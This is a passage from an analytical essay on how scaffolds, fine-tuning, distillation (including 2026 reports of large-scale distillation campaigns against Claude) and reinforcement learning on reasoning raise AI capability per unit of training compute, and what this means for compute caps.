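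The advantage in points shrinks as the model improves, but the strongest model had only ten points left to gain. On an S-curve from 0 to 100%, equal multiples of the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) correspond to equal multiples of training compute. By that measure, the gain didn't shrink. I wouldn't put much weight on the last two figures, because they depend on scores near the ceiling and an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a simple success rate. But they do show that a shrinking advantage in points is weak evidence of a shrinking compute-equivalent gain.

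### Gains that move into the model

Training a model to use tools shrinks the measured gain from giving it tools or prompts, mostly because the training raises the baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation traces this for chain of thought, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached the public in o1, a model trained to reason step by step. Asking such a model to reason step by step adds little because it already does. Applying the 2023 factor of 9 to a 2026 reasoning model would therefore count the same improvement twice, but an estimate of what a plain pretrained model could become would still have to include it.

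On software tasks, an elaborate scaffold adds little beyond what a simple one provides. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes large early gains from a few basic parts, such as a command line and a file of notes, after which further work improves safety and convenience more than success. Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, scores about 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

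*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, shows that the choice of scaffold made less difference to a newer generation of models on the same test. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The 100% ceiling doesn't explain the narrower range, because the odds of solving an issue also rose less, by a factor of 1.3 from the lowest to the highest Claude score compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o. The Claude range mixes two models, so the true effect of the scaffold may be smaller still.

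The gains shrink when developers have trained the model on that kind of task and the scaffold handles the basics, most clearly in software repair. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gains shrink less on unfamiliar tasks, and that a modern model performs much worse without a scaffold that handles the basics.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that basic tools give diminishing returns as models improve, while complex scaffolds can give increasing returns. An obvious reason is that a scaffold splitting a job into forty steps is useless if the model fails at one step in five, but a better model can finish the whole chain. Early results on chain-of-thought prompting fit this pattern, since it usually helped larger models more than smaller ones.

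The best direct test is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which registered in advance the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first, one of which also has a copy of the model review progress. On the easier questions, the prediction held within Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions it did not hold, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus scored 56% on these with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best.

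I would be cautious about relying on the 28-point gap. Starace left out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the scaffolds may have supplied planning that Opus would normally do unaided. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Those two shared one set of tools and raised Opus's results by nearly the same amount, so the tools could account for much of the gain. GPT-5.5, another flagship model, showed a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions.

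Other evidence is also mixed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, shows less room for improvement as the weaker model gets better, although the best scaffolds still corrected about 83% of the errors. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that preserving reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-6 Astra's score at its highest setting from 62.7% to 98.6%. This gain of 36 points compares with 25 for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of games.

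The gain from a scaffold seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model, and these results don't support a general rule that stronger models gain more. Claude Opus 5.5 repairs software almost as well in a bare loop as in any other setup, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra gained a lot on tasks where the plainer setup was failing. A dangerous capability that a model is about to acquire is by definition a task where the plainer setup still fails. The near-zero differences on SWE-bench are therefore a poor guide to how far a scaffold could lower the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, and I expect a larger effect than they suggest, with wide uncertainty.

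### Why a scaffold spreads

A scaffold is a program and some text, which anyone can copy in seconds. Some scaffolds, such as mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, are free to download. Even without the code, a competent programmer can often rebuild a scaffold from a paper that describes the method. Goemans and colleagues write that the method "proliferates freely" once it is known, unlike a proprietary model, whose developer can keep the weights on secure servers.

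Copying matters more because scaffolds often work with models they weren't written for. Liu and Han ran their three scaffolds with models from several companies, and most pairings worked about equally well. *Harness Engineering* also covers a scaffold that a program improved automatically, starting from a bare command line, and that carried over to four families of models. Transfer isn't perfect, as the Qwen result showed, but a user can try several scaffolds on a new model and keep the best.

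Writing a new scaffold is getting easier too. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had leading models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. The results ranged from zero to near the maximum, and letting the models revise their work didn't reliably help. But someone who can test many scaffolds needs only one that works well.

Scaffolds complicate a cap on training compute because publishing one can improve every compatible existing model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor for dangerous uses and refuse them. It has no such control over a model whose weights are public, and the user's main remaining expense is then the compute to run it.

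## Fine-tuning and training on model-generated data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model has the improvement and each answer takes no more compute than before. A scaffold, by contrast, helps a model only while the scaffold is running. As before, this section gives compute-equivalent gains as multiples of pretraining compute alone. A model's "own compute" means its pretraining and fine-tuning compute combined.

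### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining starts from random weights and runs through trillions of tokens on every subject, because the model has to learn language, facts and patterns of reasoning all at once. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic, but it starts from a model that has already learned these and trains it on a much smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose.

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can have a large effect because a pretrained model often has abilities that it rarely displays. The model has learned to continue text as it would appear on the internet, where a hard question may be followed by a wrong answer, a joke or another question. Fine-tuning makes the useful continuation the likely one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite studies of models' inner workings which found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens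 mechanisms that pretraining had already produced. They accept the common view that fine-tuning adjusts a model's general ability without raising it much. They estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4% as much compute as the original training improves general ability by only about 2%.

The gain can be far larger on a single kind of task. The standard example is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific text. The usual software for turning papers and web pages into training text strips out symbols and formatting, which ruins the formulas. Google wrote software that preserved the formulas and trained PaLM on the resulting 118 gigabytes of text. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 10% as much compute as pretraining, based on 1,024 chips running for 29 days against 6,144 chips for 50 days.

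After this training, the smallest PaLM beat the largest on the MATH competition problems. If the training also added 10% to the small model's compute, its total was 1.1 times the original amount, while the largest model had used 67 times that amount, or about 60 times as much as the small model's new total. Unlike the figure of 1,200,000, this estimate doesn't rely on a fitted line. The gain was much smaller on tests where ordinary PaLM already did well.

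InstructGPT shows that fine-tuning can improve a model with little compute. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 human-written demonstrations of a model following instructions. People then compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model rated highly. These steps took about 0.3% of the compute used in pretraining. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarising, although GPT-3 had taken more than 130 times as much compute.

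The better-known gain of 3,900 is less reliable. No two GPT-3 models in the comparison were that far apart in compute, so Davidson and colleagues multiplied a gain of 30 from the demonstrations by a gain of 130 from the reinforcement learning. They also warn that the gain was measured by people's preference, which the training optimised. InstructGPT gained nothing on many ordinary language tests, probably because GPT-3 was already doing what the user asked on them.

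The 2% average and the 60-fold saving on MATH are compatible because the average describes a model's ability across many tasks and the saving describes its ability at one. An estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous is for one named capability, so it should allow for task-specific gains like the one on MATH. Researchers have to measure such gains separately for harmful skills.

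### Learning from a stronger model

The cheapest source of training examples is often a better model. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. In the older form, the student trains on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. These carry more information per token than ordinary text because they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. In the form now common for language models, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on the text, which requires no access to the teacher's weights.

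DistilBERT, an early case, was a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

In 2023, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft made Orca by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on about six million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with detailed explanations. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% of the compute used in Orca's pretraining. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a wide range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so Davidson and colleagues used the middle of a range from 4 to 24. They also mention evidence that imitation helps only on the kinds of task covered by the teacher model's answers, though Orca seemed to be an exception.

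Training Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-4, one of its two teachers, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by common estimates, or roughly 240 times as much. Orca's compute was enough for a model of ChatGPT's quality only because a much larger model already existed to teach it, so Orca's training run alone is a misleading guide to the compute needed for that quality.

If training BERT took 100 units of compute, distilling DistilBERT from it took 3, so developers starting without BERT would have needed 103 units to produce DistilBERT this way.

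In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary pretraining. They trained teacher and student models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured the students' error in predicting text. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. If the teacher has to be trained as well and will be used for only one student, ordinary pretraining is the better use of compute. Given enough data and compute, distillation never reached a lower error than ordinary pretraining.

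Running the teacher also takes compute. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training on very small models, counting the teacher's computation as well as the student's. Distillation needed less data, but with two of the three teachers it used more compute to reach the same quality.

Distillation therefore moves much of the compute to an earlier training run, often in another company. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute a developer needs by up to about a factor of ten. The presence of a stronger teacher therefore belongs among the enhancements $E$ in an estimate of danger onset. Suppose that a capability first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP in models trained without a teacher. Once people can query one such model, a student might reach the capability with 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that stopped all training above 10²⁴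 FLOP but left today's models in use would give every later student a teacher trained with far more compute than the cap allows.

However, distillation lowers the compute needed only for abilities that some model already has. Davidson and colleagues point out that it can't improve the largest models, because they have no better model to learn from. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students overtake their teachers, but they also saw what researchers call the capacity gap, where past some point a better teacher produces a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it well.

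### Rivals' models in 2026

In 2026, the uncounted compute in distillation became a political issue. That February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, it said, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

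By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven companies and gives counts for these five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
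| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Training on all this takes little compute. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained a thousand tokens, the total would be about 150 billion. One pass over them with a model the size of Llama 3 405B takes about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of what Llama's pretraining took. Long programming sessions could contain many times more text, but training on them would still take much less compute than a frontier pretraining run.

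The same month, an advisory from three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. It also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the data taken from other models. This is the same problem as with Orca, measured in dollars. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1 and V3 first appeared, so they can have contributed only to later versions.

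Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has reasons to credit their progress to copying. It can count the exchanges on its own servers, and it says it traced the accounts through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies' records. But it can't observe how much its models' answers improved the rival models, and nobody has published a compute-equivalent gain for any of them. A capable Chinese model trained with little compute may show that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, or that the developer benefited from the compute used to train another company's model. An estimate of yearly software progress that includes such models will mix the two effects.

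In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model gained abilities relevant to biology and hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. The proposed explanation is that the distilled model learns general reasoning and applies it everywhere. This conflicts with the view that fine-tuning only adjusts what a model can already do, and with evidence that imitation improves a model only in the subjects covered. Anthropic gives no test scores for this finding, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the finding holds, removing dangerous subjects from the frontier model's answers would protect less than it seems to.

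Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would still have left Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges in three months, nearly as many as all three February campaigns together. Companies can also buy the data secondhand. SenseTime, another of the seven, obtained users' conversations with Claude from outside vendors who had recorded them. No such defence exists for a model with public weights, because anyone running it can read every probability it produces.

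### A model that teaches itself

All the methods described so far require a stronger model to copy. If a cap on training compute held everywhere and the stronger models were gone, the remaining possibility would be that a model could learn from data it generates itself.

Patrick Haluptzok and colleagues tried a small version of this in 2022. A language model wrote programming puzzles and attempted solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the team fine-tuned the model on those that worked. The improved model then wrote more puzzles. According to Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning on a million examples took about 0.04% of the compute used in pretraining, and it helped the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in training compute would have. The baseline was weak because it had no fine-tuning for programming. In a separate experiment, a smaller model learned from a larger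 one's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 38.2% when the interpreter had removed the wrong solutions, but only to 21.5% when it hadn't.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how a laboratory could do this with frontier models. He distinguishes two ways in which inference compute could undermine a cap on training compute. A user can run the finished model with more of it, or a developer can use it to produce training data.

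1. Take a model and let it use far more compute on each problem than a customer would pay for, by reasoning at length or by making many attempts.
2. Keep only the good answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check them. For an essay, the system might edit several drafts over several rounds and keep the best.
3. Train a model of the same size to produce those answers directly, without the long reasoning.
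4. Give the new model the same generous budget, so that it can solve problems that the old one couldn't, and repeat.

After each round, the model can do with little inference compute what its predecessor could do only with much more. The gains from using extra compute on each answer are now built into the weights.

Generating the data takes most of the compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at each of ten million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, and the developer keeps one attempt per problem. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the attempts takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the kept attempts, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth as much. A rule that counted only the training step would miss nearly all of this compute. Whether a rule also counts the compute used for generation depends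 on its wording.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017, is the precedent for training on model-generated data. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. A search program called this network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and so played better than the network could alone. DeepMind had two copies of the system play 25,000 games against each other, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the result of each game. This improved the network, which made the next search stronger.

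AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, and beat it 100 games to none after 72 hours. Progress stopped after 40 days and 29 million games. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, AlphaGo Zero was then rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The loop had taught the network to play well without search, but search still added another 2,130 points. If language models behaved the same way, the loop would improve what a model can do unaided, and using more compute at inference would still add a large further gain.

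Go is unusually well suited to the method because the rules determine who has won, so the training signal is never wrong, and a computer can play millions of games. Mathematics and programming come fairly close to this. Checking an answer about growing a dangerous pathogen requires a laboratory experiment, which would slow this kind of training in biology unless reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over. Anthropic's distillation experiments suggest it might.

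Ord is unsure that the loop would work for language models. It might level off quickly, take too long or too many rounds, or need a larger network each time to hold what the last one learned. The capacity gap gives some reason to take the last worry seriously. The teacher is the model with the large compute budget, and as it gets further ahead, a student of fixed size may no longer be able to learn from it. The loop would then produce gains for a few rounds and plateau, which would still help a developer just below a cap.

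### Looking for the loop

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of this loop in public data. The loop needs so many answers that it is practical only when they are cheap to generate, which favors small models. The study compared the size of released models with the compute-optimal size for their training budgets. It found that the ratio of actual to optimal size is multiplied by about 0.58 each year, so it halves every 15 months. Developers are training smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal. Meanwhile, the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks has fallen by a median of about 73-fold a year, though the estimate varies a lot with the method.

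Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions are in place but that the loop is "not directly observable" in the data. The first claim is well supported. But a company with hundreds of millions of users would also choose small, heavily trained models to reduce the cost of serving those users, so the trend toward such models would look the same if nobody were running the loop. The data consist of benchmark scores, prices, and estimates of size and training compute. None of these show where a laboratory got its training examples, so failing to observe the loop is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

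There may also be a limit to how far models can shrink. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues suggesting that below a certain size a model can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it sees, because common tasks use up its capacity. Dangerous capabilities are likely to be among the rare and complex ones. If so, a small model could keep improving at ordinary programming for many rounds while gaining few of the capabilities a cap is meant to prevent.

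Epoch AI noted in its newsletter that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and it considers better data a more likely cause than better algorithms. Text written by models (synthetic data) is one source of better data. But leading developers also spend billions of dollars on data, much of it on human experts and on practice tasks for models, and some estimates of software progress remain very high even when researchers try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Forecasters have no measured gain to use for the loop of training models on model-generated data. The loop is still a reason to put somewhat more probability on AI becoming dangerous at a low level of training compute, particularly for skills that a computer can check.

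## Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning also trains a model on its own attempts, and researchers have published measurements of it. OpenAI introduced the first well-known model trained this way, o1, in September 2024, and its rivals soon followed. Compute-equivalent gains are again multiples of pretraining compute alone, while RL's share is its fraction of all training compute, including pretraining.

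### The training loop

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then run a reinforcement learning loop with four steps.

1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer.
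3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, often simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then attempts the next problems.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, GRPO makes attempts like those four more likely and attempts like the other twelve less likely. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance. Training therefore works only on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

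The reward also carries little information, because one number covers a chain of reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining corrects the model on every token. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Each token of an attempt takes about eight floating-point operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds, each with 512 problems, 16 attempts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. That comes to at most 27 billion tokens and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on ten trillion tokens would take about 280 times as much compute.

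RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because much of the work is running the model. Epoch AI assumes that developers reach 5–20% of a chip's peak speed during RL, compared with 15–35% during pretraining. An inspector who used the pretraining figure to estimate an RL run's FLOP from chip-hours would overestimate it by roughly a factor of two.

### What the first reasoning models gained

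The estimated gain of 9 for o1 over GPT-4o comes from a single test, a set of science questions called GPQA, with o1 on its high reasoning setting. Epoch AI made the same calculation for other OpenAI models, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and for two mathematics tests. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their baselines.

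Part of the gain comes from the longer thinking that the training makes possible. Epoch AI could measure this part separately for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can switch its extended thinking on or off. With thinking off, the model showed about half of the total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a log scale, and switching thinking on added the other half. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.

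Even with thinking off, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as its predecessor's. Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare the two models at equal length and found only a small improvement from training. Most of the gain came from the newer model's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Much of the tenfold gain therefore disappears if the user has a small inference budget.

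About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no gain, including GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Scores on most other tests rose by more than 5 percentage points. RL works best on tasks with short answers that a computer can check, and tests tend to be of this kind, so the share of real tasks without a gain is probably higher than 10%. With a large thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA.

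Companies have recently published data that separate pretraining from RL more cleanly. A developer can measure pretraining loss before RL begins, so, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, the figure doesn't depend on RL at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of general capability:

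| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model without reasoning training. Its extra pretraining added 10 points to GPT-4o's score on this index, while o1's reasoning training and longer thinking added 15.5. Reasoning therefore raised the score more than the increase in pretraining compute from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did, although outsiders can only estimate the size of that increase. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with almost identical losses show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

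According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5. This conclusion probably gives RL too much credit, since better tools and fine-tuning data also improved these models. But it's hard to explain the jump from GPT-4o to o3 without RL, and a cap based on how capable pretrained models were in 2023 would not have accounted for that jump.

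### Ord's exchange rates

The early gains took little extra compute because developers started from very little RL compute. To predict what more RL would add, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against a hundredfold range of compute on a log scale. One chart varies the compute used for RL, and the other varies the compute used to answer.

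A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many percentage points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3 supports this figure, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

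Ord checked this rate on later models. If RL is half as effective as inference per order of magnitude, ten times more RL compute should be worth about three times more inference. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was the same size on two other tests, which would fit this rate if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

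Ord compared RL with pretraining using two earlier studies, one of them on board games. Both estimated that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL to match 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

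On these figures, multiplying RL compute by $r$ has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by $r^{1/3}$. Ten times more RL compute is equivalent to about 2.2 times more pretraining compute, and 1,000 times more RL compute is equivalent to 10 times more pretraining compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile while it used little compute. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one more jump, or perhaps two, that would take relatively little extra compute.

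The same exchange rate suggests how a developer should divide a fixed amount of training compute. Let $P$ be pretraining compute, $R$ the compute used for RL, and $C$ the total that a cap allows. The developer wants to maximise

$$P \times R^{1/3} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P + R = C$$

The best choice is to use a quarter of the capped compute for RL ($R = C/4$). Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be 7.5 × 10²³ for pretraining and 2.5 × 10²³ for RL. That split reduces pretraining compute by only about 0.12 orders of magnitude, so a cap that counts both stages barely limits RL.

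### The reply from Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because the slopes come from a few points on a company's launch charts and outsiders don't know the details that might have affected them. It also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. This objection matters less now, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the later version of Ord's essay, reproduces a labelled chart that confirms the hundredfold range.

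The stronger objection is that better algorithms can make RL more productive. In one comparison, a newer recipe, Scaled RL, gained more than twice as many points as GRPO from the same increase in compute on comparable tests. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost, and developers have since built better and more varied practice tasks.

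If the slope doubled, 100 times more RL would take accuracy from 20% to 80%, as 100 times more inference does. Matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 times more RL instead of 1,000,000. The exponent in the formula would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, and the best share for RL from 25% to 40%. The amount of RL needed to match a large increase in pretraining is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude, while the best division of a fixed total changes much less.

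A single exchange rate may not exist. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to allocate compute within RL, found that the results of more RL depend on both total compute and how the base model and the practice problems interact. Ord's charts cover only one company's models on one kind of problem.

### The chess experiment

Measuring how pretraining affects RL requires varying both, which would be far too expensive with frontier models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) used chess instead, because small models can learn to play reasonably well and a computer can check every move.

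Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the chess website Lichess. The vocabulary had only 81 tokens, and each move took four. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with artificial reasoning that lists several ways the game could continue before choosing one. The models reasoned entirely in chess moves. In the RL stage, a model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

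For four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, Shen and colleagues ran RL on versions with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. One formula fitted the results:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the proportion of puzzles the model solves in a single attempt, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is RL compute, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function $f$ gives the model's score when $C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

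Pretraining affects both a model's score after RL and how fast it improves during RL. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score more closely as RL compute grew (the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the token count. Model size mattered less than the number of pretraining tokens.

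Suppose, hypothetically, that a weak model scores 40% at the reference amount of RL compute and gains 6 points for each tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained model scores 50% and gains 8. The weak model needs about 46 times the reference amount to reach 50%. If the developer then gives the better model 100 times the reference amount, it scores 66%, and the weak model would need more than 20,000 times the reference amount to match it. Under the formula, more RL can make up for less pretraining, but the RL compute needed rises steeply with the score to be matched.

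Shen and colleagues also worked out how to divide a total compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a poorly pretrained model achieves little. As the budget grows, extra pretraining adds less, and RL's best share rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. When they used the fitted formula to choose model size as well, RL's best share rose from about 20% for 50 million parameters to 28% for 680 million. These figures are close to the 25% that Ord's exchange rate implies, but the agreement could be a coincidence, since the two estimates come from very different tasks and scales.

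To check whether their chess results held in mathematics, Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each version with RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the versions with more pretraining improved faster.

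The direction of these results probably holds for large models, but the numbers may not. A chess engine checks answers perfectly, chess reasoning needs no knowledge of the world, and the formula is a straight-line approximation that fails as scores approach their maximum. The RL runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the 10²⁴ cap that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. Shen and colleagues warn against using their exponents to make predictions about language models.

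### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, an attacker with time to make a thousand attempts gains less from RL than single-attempt scores suggest. Researchers test whether RL has only this effect by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once.

In the chess experiment, RL greatly increased the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt. It hardly changed the share that the larger models solved within 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute for raising that share. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

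Cheng and colleagues found the same mixed results in language models. After RL on mathematics problems, their models usually solved more problems in one attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task on which the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised a Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

They also compared the methods the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL. It used fewer distinct methods per question after RL (2.66 on average, down from 3.24). But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those methods would probably have appeared in a larger sample, so this is weak evidence that RL introduced them.

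Training on one subject didn't reliably help with others. On many tasks outside mathematics, RL on the same mathematics problems improved either the Qwen model or a Gemma model and made the other worse. So a developer can't assume that RL on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, will yield the same gain in biology.

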